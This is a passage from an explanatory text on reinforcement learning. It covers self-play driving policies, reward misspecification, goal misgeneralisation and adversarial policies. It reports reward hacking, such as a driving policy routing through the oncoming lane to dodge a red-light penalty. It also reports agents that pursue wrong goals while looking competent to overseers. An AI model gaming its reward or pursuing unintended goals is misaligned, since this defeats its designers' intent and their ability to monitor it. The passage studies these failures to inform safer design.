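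Gigaflow also gives the policy information that a real car has to work out from its sensors, such as where the road edge is, whether a shape is a cyclist or a signpost, how fast it is moving and which traffic light applies. It doesn't model objects blocking the view of others, so the policy's inputs include a pedestrian behind a parked van if the pedestrian is among the 20 nearest road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they left out most of perception and that their results don't yet show anything about driving in the physical world.

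The simulated traffic was also simpler than real traffic. It had no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalkers, according to Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, who built a rival simulator at the company Applied Intuition. *SHRED* (2026) adds that pedestrians and cyclists moved according to the same equations as cars. It is unclear how easily others can repeat the result. A policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), built on Gigaflow's ideas but trained on a single city, did worse than Gigaflow's policy on CARLA and Waymax.

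### Effective driving that people cannot anticipate

Self-play can also teach a policy a convention that human drivers don't follow, and better sensors would not solve this. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both move to their right or both move to their left, they pass safely and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −1. Copies of one policy can settle on either side and get a perfect score. A policy that has settled on the left will then collide with every human driver who moves right, although it never had a collision in training.

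The reward in this example is accurate, but it doesn't specify which convention to follow. Real traffic has many such conventions, including how small a gap a driver may pull into and who goes first when a lane ends. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Gigaflow's designers dealt with this partly by rewarding lane position, comfort and other features of normal driving. But a designer has to think of a convention before adding a reward term for it, and then has to choose the term's weight.

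In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policy learned driving conventions from a small amount of human driving data. They call the method "spiced" self-play.

First, they trained a network to imitate human drivers. This clone, written τ, gives a probability for each action a driver might take after observation o. They then froze it and trained a new policy π by self-play, minimising

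L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[ D(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o)) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, and L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The second term is a penalty for departing from the clone, and λ, which was 0.075, sets its strength. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) · ln( τ(a) / π(a) )

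Take an invented junction where the clone gives way 80% of the time and drives on 20% of the time:

| Policy gives way | Divergence | Penalty with λ = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 3.19 | 0.24 |

The penalty is zero when the policy matches the clone and grows quickly as the policy becomes less likely to do something people usually do. It is milder when the policy sometimes does something people rarely or never do. If the clone always gave way and the policy drove on 10% of the time, the divergence would be only 0.11.

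The average is over situations that the policy itself gets into, including many that the human drivers never encountered, where the clone's choice of action may be poor. Cornelisse and colleagues' clone, trained on 30 minutes of human driving, completed only 37% of test scenes on its own. The policy trained with it completed 97%, because the penalty was weak enough for the rewards to outweigh it when the clone's choices were bad. *SPACeR* had used a similar penalty with a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how little human data would be enough.

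### What 30 minutes of human driving changed

The policies were tested on 10,000 new nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The policy drove one car, and all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a road user in front of it.

| Method | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Completed safely |
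|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training with thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more human data reduced them little further. The resulting rate was less than half that of SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings. The 52 days count only the recording car's driving, but SMART also learned from the vehicles around it, so its human data totaled several times that amount.

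But the policy with 30 minutes of data also left the road more than twice as often as the one without any. The two effects almost cancelled out, so the share of scenes completed safely barely changed. The data mainly improved how the policy behaved around others. It kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way more often at junctions.

The spiced policy also drove more slowly, finishing its drives in 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 for ordinary self-play. The discount factor helps explain the difference. At 0.99 for each tenth of a second, reaching a destination is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4, so the reward favours driving fast even though it has no term for speed. The penalty for departing from human driving partly offsets this.

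Slower driving also made the collisions less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the sudden change in the car's speed in each at-fault collision. This change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the 213 collisions without human data (about 50), but in only about one of the 62 collisions with human data.

The advantage over imitation was less clear in hard situations. On the 200 test scenes where the most paths crossed, the policy with 30 minutes of human data was at fault in 2.6% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for SMART. The policy still reached its destination safely far more often than SMART did.

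### The data account and the number of maps

The 30 minutes are a small part of what the policy learned from:

| Entry | What spiced self-play used |
|---|---|
| Real interaction | None |
| Demonstrations | 200 recorded drives of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in total |
| Simulated experience | 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years |
| Earlier datasets | Road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes |
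| Human resets and tuning | No resets; choice of the reward, λ and other settings |

The simulated part of the training took only 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, but the training also used 125 hours of recorded traffic, in the form of 50,000 nine-second scenes (fourth row). The self-play agents did not copy the movements in these scenes, but each vehicle started where a real one had started and had to go where the real one went. These starting points and destinations contain information about human driving, such as which side of the road traffic uses.

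Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much the variety of scenes matters by training on fewer of them. These are the at-fault collision rates on the 200 hard test scenes, with ten attempts at each:

| Scenes used for self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

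With only ten training scenes, the policy was at fault in more than a third of attempts, even with human data. Increasing the number of scenes from ten to 1,000 reduced the at-fault rate far more than adding human driving data did at any point. Using more than 10,000 brought no clear further gain. On ordinary test scenes, the rate with 30 minutes of human data fell from 14% with ten training scenes to 0.7% with 50,000.

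The Donkey cars that failed on unfamiliar tracks had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Gigaflow succeeded with eight maps, but each was a whole town with random starting points and destinations. Each of these scenes covers only the surroundings of a nine-second drive.

### Traffic that does not react

Replayed road users don't respond to the policy, so collision rates can be too low or too high. Suppose the policy pulls in 5 metres ahead of a replayed car that is going 5 metres per second faster. A person would brake, but the replayed car hits the policy's car a second later. Because the replayed car came from behind, the policy is not counted as at fault. The at-fault rate therefore leaves out some collisions that bad driving caused, while the rate for all collisions includes some that a real driver would have prevented. Neither rate measures how often other road users would have had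 to brake hard.

A policy can also adapt to replayed traffic, which does not react to it. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the recordings had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of replayed scenes, fewer than any spiced policy. When these agents drove among copies of themselves, which do react, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2%. The policies with the lowest collision rate in replayed traffic were therefore not the ones that coped best with traffic that reacts.

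Testing with IDM vehicles only partly solves the problem that replayed traffic doesn't react, because IDM vehicles adjust their speed but not their path. On the 200 hard scenes, the policy with 30 minutes of human data was at fault in 2.8% of attempts with IDM vehicles, close to its 2.6% with replayed traffic. None of these tests included people who could react to the policy, and Cornelisse and colleagues say how well either result carries over to real roads is still an open question.

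### From object lists to camera images

All of these policies receive a list of objects, which a car with cameras has to produce from its images or do without. Training on images from the start would be extremely slow. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues say that simulators that draw realistic images run at tens of frames per second. At 50 frames per second, 20 billion steps would take more than 12 years.

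Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used much simpler images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and people as boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres, and can produce about 50,000 views a second on one graphics processor. That leaves the cost of running and training a large vision network, which is still too high for billions of steps. So they trained in three stages:

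1. A small "teacher" policy learned by self-play from object lists, much as in Gigaflow, for 25 billion steps.
2. A "student" network drove every vehicle using the simplified images. At each step, the teacher showed what it would have done from the same position, and the student learned to match it. This took 150 million steps.
3. The team paired real camera images with simplified drawings of the same scenes. They then trained the vision part of the student to produce the same internal signals for both, and left the part that plans the route unchanged.

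The second stage uses DAgger, a form of imitation learning. Unlike in ordinary imitation, the student makes its own mistakes during training and the teacher corrects them, for example when the student drifts towards the verge. In a test with a smaller network, reinforcement learning from images needed about 3,000 times as many steps as DAgger to reach the same driving score.

Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. A network that outputs a single planned path scored 33.2 on average, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained to imitate people. A stronger network that chooses among 64 possible paths scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 when trained to imitate people. The first network's score fell to 18.5 without the training to match internal signals. Much of what it had learned therefore depended on the link between drawings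 and photographs.

In the most difficult scenes, where other vehicles tried to cause collisions, the stronger network scored 21.6, against 32.5 for its imitation-trained counterpart. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitator tended to drive fast and escape, while their own network gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole test, their network's average speed in a collision was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator, so a passenger might prefer it despite its lower score in the most difficult scenes.

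The student copied no human driving, but the method still relied on 335,000 recorded 20-second scenes, or about 1,860 hours of traffic, for its maps and starting positions. It also needed the paired images. *SHRED* mentions another approach, TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play policy to a pretrained vision network.

Simplified drawings also leave out debris, rain and glare, so the student cannot learn from them how to drive in those conditions. The teacher also has information about objects that the student's camera cannot see. If the teacher brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, the student has to learn to brake in a scene that looks the same as one in which the teacher drives on.

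## A 2026 driving policy that went around the red-light line

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow's policy themselves, so a similar attempt by another group is a useful check on their approach. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia trained two policies by self-play on a map of their own city. They tested the policies on two of the benchmarks used for Gigaflow and watched recordings of the failures. Both policies scored far below Gigaflow's on CARLA. Some of their infractions were dangerous driving, but many occurred because the training reward didn't penalise the same things the benchmark counted as infractions.

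### Training on a map of Tartu

The map has 436 km of lanes, from residential streets to junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. For each episode, the simulator picked a 200 by 200 metre area and placed 32 vehicles in it, along with parked cars and pedestrians who crossed the road on fixed paths. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds, and the policy chose a steering angle and an acceleration ten times a second.

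The reward function closely followed Gigaflow's:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge | −C · (1 + 0.1v), with C between 0 and 1 and v the speed in metres per second |
| Crossing a traffic-light line on red | A penalty between 0 and 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harshly | A penalty between 0 and 0.01 at every step |
| Position and direction in the lane | Small rewards and penalties at every step |
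| Crossing the line at a stop or give-way sign | None |

As in Gigaflow, Sisask and colleagues sampled separate reward weights for each vehicle and gave it those weights as inputs. For the tests, they set the weights to their maximum. At that setting, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 from the reward, as much as reaching eight waypoints adds, and crossing a red-light line subtracts 1.

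One policy used a Deep Sets network and the other a Transformer, each with about 600,000 parameters. The Deep Sets network encodes each nearby object separately as a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value at each position across the lists. It also has a memory. The Transformer compares every object with every other one but uses only the current moment as input. Each model trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The Transformer runs more slowly, so it gathered only 57 years of simulated driving in that time, compared with 630 for Deep Sets.

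### The scores on CARLA

CARLA scores a car by multiplying the percentage of the route it completes by a factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets these factors at 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light and two stop signs scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 44.8.

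The last three columns of the table give infractions per kilometre:

| Routes and policy | Driving score | Route completed | Red lights | Stop signs | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard test routes: Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Leaderboard test routes: Transformer | 29 | 84% | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Leaderboard test routes: Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
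| LAV: Deep Sets | 27 | 52% | 1.12 | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| LAV: Transformer | 17 | 80% | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| LAV: Gigaflow | 99 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6: Deep Sets | 18 | 36% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Longest6: Transformer | 23 | 67% | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Longest6: Gigaflow | 92 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes.

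On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer drove much further than Deep Sets and had fewer collisions, but its score was no higher, partly because the scoring formula can favour a car that stops early. A car that stops halfway with no infractions scores 50, while one that finishes after running two red lights scores 49. CARLA's organisers later changed the formula because entrants could raise their scores by choosing the best moment to stop.

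### Two definitions of running a red light

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training penalty applied only if the car touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car is past the line but not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. The same manoeuvre therefore drew no penalty in training but reduced the test score by 30%.

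These violations seem to come from a mismatch between two scoring rules. The recordings support this explanation, but the team presents it as a hypothesis and did not retrain the policy with CARLA's rule to see whether the violations disappeared. The mismatch also doesn't explain why Gigaflow's policy, whose reward had a very similar red-light penalty, committed almost no violations under the same check in CARLA.

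The mismatch would not explain the whole gap. If the 84% applied equally to all routes, removing those violations would cut the Transformer's rate on the Leaderboard routes from 2.20 to about 0.35 per kilometre, still far above Gigaflow's 0.01.

### Around the end of the line

In the other 16% of cases, about 18 violations, the car drove around the line. The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, but not across the oncoming lane. The car could move into the oncoming lane and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

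The reward was misspecified, and going around the red-light line was reward hacking, like the boat's circling in the lagoon. The evidence is more direct than for the other 84%, because the recordings show the car's path and, under the reward rules, that path avoided the red-light penalty.

The detour carried some penalty, because the reward penalised facing the wrong way along a lane. If the simulator measured this against the lane the car was in, the penalty was at most about 0.25 per second. Two seconds in the oncoming lane would then add a penalty of up to about 0.5, half the penalty for crossing the line. For half the vehicles in training, the weight on this term was at most a tenth of its maximum, so their penalty for the same detour would be 0.05 or less. Gigaflow had a similar term, with a penalty of up to about 0.28 per second at 10 metres per second, so a stricter penalty for driving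 against traffic probably does not explain why its policy ran so few red lights.

Extending the line across the whole road would not fix the reward, because vehicles leaving the junction would then have to cross it. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. The penalty would need an exception for cars that entered on green and are still crossing when the light changes.

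Another benchmark might not have exposed the problem. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations and strongly rewards progress. A car that used the oncoming lane to avoid waiting could gain points there for progress, though it might lose some for driving in the wrong direction.

### Stop signs and who gives way

The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Give-way signs are much more common in the city, so the team treated every such line as a give-way line and included no reward for stopping. They then watched 117 of the policy's stop-sign violations in CARLA:

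- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24%, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, about 16 cases, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The first two groups mainly reflect a mismatch between scoring rules, because the designers did not want the car to stop at an empty junction but CARLA's rules required it to. The dangerous cases are better described as reward misspecification. The designers wanted the car to give way, but its only incentive to do so was the collision penalty, so it was not penalized for forcing another driver to brake.

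A separate test supports this reading. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which one vehicle approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if neither had changed speed. The policy controlled both vehicles and avoided a collision every time, but in 59% of the scenes the vehicle on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When the team hid the stop lines and reran the scenes, the outcome changed in only one, so there was no evidence that the policy used the lines to decide who should go first.

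It is less clear whether the missing reward explains the gap with Gigaflow. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe a penalty for running stop signs in their main text, but their detailed list of reward terms includes a penalty for red lights and none for stop signs. If Gigaflow had no stop-sign penalty, its policy learned to stop at CARLA's stop signs, or at least to pass the benchmark's check, without one.

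Adding the missing term is also difficult. The Tartu team has not found a general way to calculate whether a vehicle gave way at a line. They suggest learning this from human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with their small set of recordings.

### Wrong turns and standoffs

The policies left the assigned route in 45% of CARLA scenarios and got stuck in 17%. CARLA ends a run when a car strays more than 30 metres from its route or takes no action for 180 seconds.

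Wrong turns often happened when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In one case, the car began to turn right towards the waypoint and then went back to the main road. These wrong turns may come from another mismatch between scoring rules, since CARLA requires a car to stay near a particular route, while the training reward did not specify how it should reach a waypoint. Poor navigation is also a plausible cause. The Tartu policies received the positions of the next two waypoints, while Gigaflow's policy also received the distance by road to its next goal, which shows how much longer a wrong turn would make the trip.

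Some of the stuck cars were in standoffs. The policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming towards it, and both braked and stayed put. This suggests distribution shift, because in training the oncoming vehicle would usually have been a copy of the policy, which might have steered around or backed up, whereas CARLA's scripted vehicle did neither.

Unfamiliar traffic is probably not the only cause, however. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts in which it keeps giving way or stays deadlocked. These failures occurred even in self-play, where the other vehicles run the same policy. The researchers' method restarts the drive from a point before the failure, with more cautious or more aggressive reward weights. The policy then learns to imitate retries that succeed without causing another vehicle to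 crash or leave the road. This resolved many of the timeouts with 1% as many steps as the original training.

Other cars stopped in the middle of tight turns that they had room to complete. Sisask and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because their policies had not trained on CARLA's maps and Gigaflow's policies had. Nobody has tested this explanation by training their policies on those maps.

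### Relying on other drivers

The policies also depended on other vehicles to prevent collisions. During the last tenth of the Transformer's training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle whose weight on collisions was below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs of vehicles would include one. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver often could not avoid a careless one.

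The same weakness appeared in Waymax, where IDM vehicles followed recorded paths. In 11% of the 56 failures the team reviewed, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. A copy of the policy driving that vehicle might have slowed down or steered away. In another 14%, the policy hit a vehicle that had braked in front of it or come from the side. These failures are consistent with distribution shift, although a better reward could also directly discourage cutting in.

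*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that its self-play policies had fewer at-fault collisions when driving among copies of themselves than among IDM vehicles, and that training for 100 billion steps did not close the gap. The paper recommends varying the reward weights, as Gigaflow did, but the Tartu team also varied them, so this does not seem to be enough by itself. Gigaflow's designers also added erratic drivers so that their policy would not depend on cooperation. Sisask and colleagues describe nothing similar in their training.

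### Steering that worked in only one simulator

The clearest case of distribution shift came before the final tests, when early versions of the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Steering commands had exact, predictable effects in the Tartu simulator, but CARLA's vehicles respond to them in a more complicated way.

The team solved this with domain randomisation, multiplying each steering and acceleration command in training by a hidden gain between 0.9 and 1.1. This changed how the simulated vehicles responded, and the policies could then drive in CARLA, which is strong evidence for distribution shift.

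They also had to limit the tyres' grip. Without a limit, early policies took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the lowest grip setting allows about 42 km/h and the highest about 57 km/h. The policy did not receive the setting, so it had to choose a speed without an exact measure of the grip.

### What went well, and how human the driving was

The Transformer learned to turn from the correct lane almost every time. Sisask and colleagues started it in the wrong lane in 128 scenes, and it turned from that lane only once. It usually changed lanes early and gradually for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which would leave a human driver behind it little time to react.

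The policy was less consistent at pedestrian crossings. When a pedestrian was waiting, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The team counts passing behind as giving way, but the simulated pedestrians always follow a fixed path. A real person might stop or turn back when a car approaches.

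The team judged these scenes against traffic rules and did not have people drive them for comparison. Waymax allows a more direct comparison with human driving because people drove the recorded scenes. The Transformer drove 20% further than the human drivers and had a collision rate of 2.20%. Deep Sets drove 37% further, with a collision rate of 4.32%, and Gigaflow drove 7% further, with a rate of 0.43%. The human recordings have a collision rate of 0.61%, but this probably includes data errors, since some scenes start with vehicles already overlapping.

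### Why the gap has no single proven cause

The two projects differed in many ways at once:

| | Tartu policies | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps | One real city, 436 km of lanes | 128 variants of eight CARLA towns |
| Parameters | About 0.6 million | 6 million |
| Graphics processors | 1 newer model | 8 older models |
| Simulated driving | 57 or 630 years | 9,500 years |

Gigaflow's policy had a clear advantage in CARLA because it had trained on versions of that simulator's maps. It also had 15 to 167 times as much practice. After about 95 years of simulated driving, more than the Transformer had in total, Gigaflow's vehicles still could not merge reliably. But more practice does not guarantee better driving, since Deep Sets had 11 times as much as the Transformer and completed less of every set of routes. Those two networks also differ in design, so neither comparison isolates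 the effect of practice.

Sisask and colleagues found in early experiments that larger networks made little difference, but network size may matter more with longer training. The software is another possible cause. According to *Pictura* (2026), which presents another driving simulator, the released version of PufferDrive lacks several of Gigaflow's features. The Tartu team built on PufferDrive but added some features of their own. Finding out which differences matter would require changing them one at a time.

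The team had not put either policy on a real car. Matiisen's *We can now drive anywhere in Tartu* describes a self-driving car that their laboratory already runs, which can travel between any two of 346 bus stops in the city. A safety driver takes over when necessary, and a remote operator can confirm that the car may cross a stop line. The self-play policies would need to handle stop lines more reliably before they could drive the car. Like Gigaflow's policy, they would also have to cope with hidden objects and detection errors.

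## Agents that failed although the reward was correct

An agent can fail when conditions change even if its reward function is correct. The early Tartu policies, for example, could not steer properly in CARLA. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skill but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. The standard example is a game character that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect.

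### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward, so the reward function exactly matches what the designers want.

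In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, using PPO, the algorithm that also trained Gigaflow's policy. Each training level had a coin worth 10 points at its end, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

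An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because many of the random places are on its route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

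### Why more of the same levels would not help

Compare an agent that heads for the coin with one that heads for the end of the level, assuming that both survive:

| Level | Heads for the coin | Heads for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Test: coin on the route to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Test: coin off the route | 10 | 0 |

Each agent earns a million points over 100,000 training levels, and their totals would still be equal over ten million levels. Discounting makes no difference, because both agents take the same route and touch the coin at the same step. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy only in response to rewards, and the rewards on these levels don't favor either goal.

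*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two goals have the same best policies in every training environment, a method that guarantees only good performance in training may produce a capable agent with either goal. Which one depends on the network and the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to recognise or give more frequent feedback, and moving right is presumably easier to learn than finding a coin.

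Even "reach the end" was an imprecise description of what the agent had learned. Its actor and critic had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it and kept going right in all 114 runs that reached it. But the critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates were about the same with or without a coin in view.

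### A small number of different levels

In CoinRun, placing the coin in a random position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further.

The extra reward at stake was tiny. If an agent that runs to the end collects a moved coin 59% of the time, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, then moving 2% of the coins reduces its average reward by

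0.02 × 0.41 × 10 ≈ 0.08 points per level

That difference is less than 1% of the 10 points available, but the algorithm can detect it. The original 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the feature that mattered.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent whose training lacked variety because the episodes were short. The agent earned reward by collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had also practised without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. The self-play drivers likewise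 improved with more road scenes.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on randomly chosen mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10% of such exceptions. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

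Designers may not know which rare levels matter, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that look for them automatically. These methods use *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999 points, which looks almost perfect. Its regret is 0 in those 999 mazes and 1 in the other. A program that selects training levels with high regret will therefore keep giving the mouse that last maze until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

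In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of the mazes. The strongest one worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. However, it calculated the best possible return exactly, which designers can rarely do. When the same method had to estimate that return from the agent's best past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. If an agent has never done well in a level, the estimated return is too low, so the estimated regret is also low and the program skips a level the agent needs. The methods also require the reward to be correct in the rare levels, and they cannot select a kind of level that the simulator never produces.

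### Opponents that win by lying down

Another agent can also create conditions that the training did not cover. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents to beat simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play. The robots had practised for at least 680 million steps, with a reward for winning and some reward shaping early on. Each opponent, or *adversarial policy*, trained against one robot whose own policy stayed fixed, and needed only 20 million steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

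In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. The table shows how often each blocker won:

| Runner | Ordinary blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker | 78% | 1% |
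| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | About 10% |

For the second row, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's inputs with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then did worse against an ordinary blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to make the runner fall. The trained blockers had learned particular postures that the runner reacted to badly, and a tester who tried a few strange opponents would probably have missed them.

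The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a humanoid loses if it falls over. One adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and its opponent fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Adversaries won 62% and 45% of games against two other opponents, less often than ordinary wrestlers did. The attack performed poorly against four-legged robots, perhaps because the adversary's body made up fewer of its opponent's inputs.

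Retraining helped the runner against the first adversary (third row) but made it somewhat worse against the ordinary blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and this adversary won at least as often as the first one had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so retraining may have fixed the original weakness but left a more ordinary one. Strong Go programs later proved vulnerable to adversarial policies too.

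These results show that a good record in self-play is weak evidence of how an agent will perform against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. The results do not transfer directly to driving, which is mostly cooperative. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser because even the best driving policy may be exploitable. For example, a pedestrian can stop any careful car by stepping into the road.

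### Are these just failures to generalise?

Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation a "strict subset" of failures to generalise, which machine-learning researchers have studied for decades. One objection is that both results are therefore ordinary and new names add nothing. Shah and colleagues defend the separate name with the example of an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

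When Shah and colleagues then flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. The competent agent did worse than an incompetent one, since doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1.

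The name is therefore useful for deciding what to monitor. An operator can easily notice and stop a stuck or erratic agent, but an agent with the wrong goal moves as smoothly as it did in training and may look purposeful to someone who does not know its intended goal. Gleave's runner, by contrast, visibly loses its competence, so its outcome is that of ordinary distribution shift. The separate name is useful only because an opponent searched for that shift and caused it.

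It is not always clear whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues define it as low reward in the new environment combined with behaviour that is better explained by a goal than by a fixed set of reactions. They tested this definition on artificial paths through a small grid and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger tasks, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

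*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers the distinction between goals and capabilities sensible as a description of behaviour, but the two are hard to separate in the planning agents it studies. These agents must judge whether they can reach a target before pursuing it, so a mistake about their own abilities can also lead them to choose the wrong target.

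### Detecting a wrong goal before use

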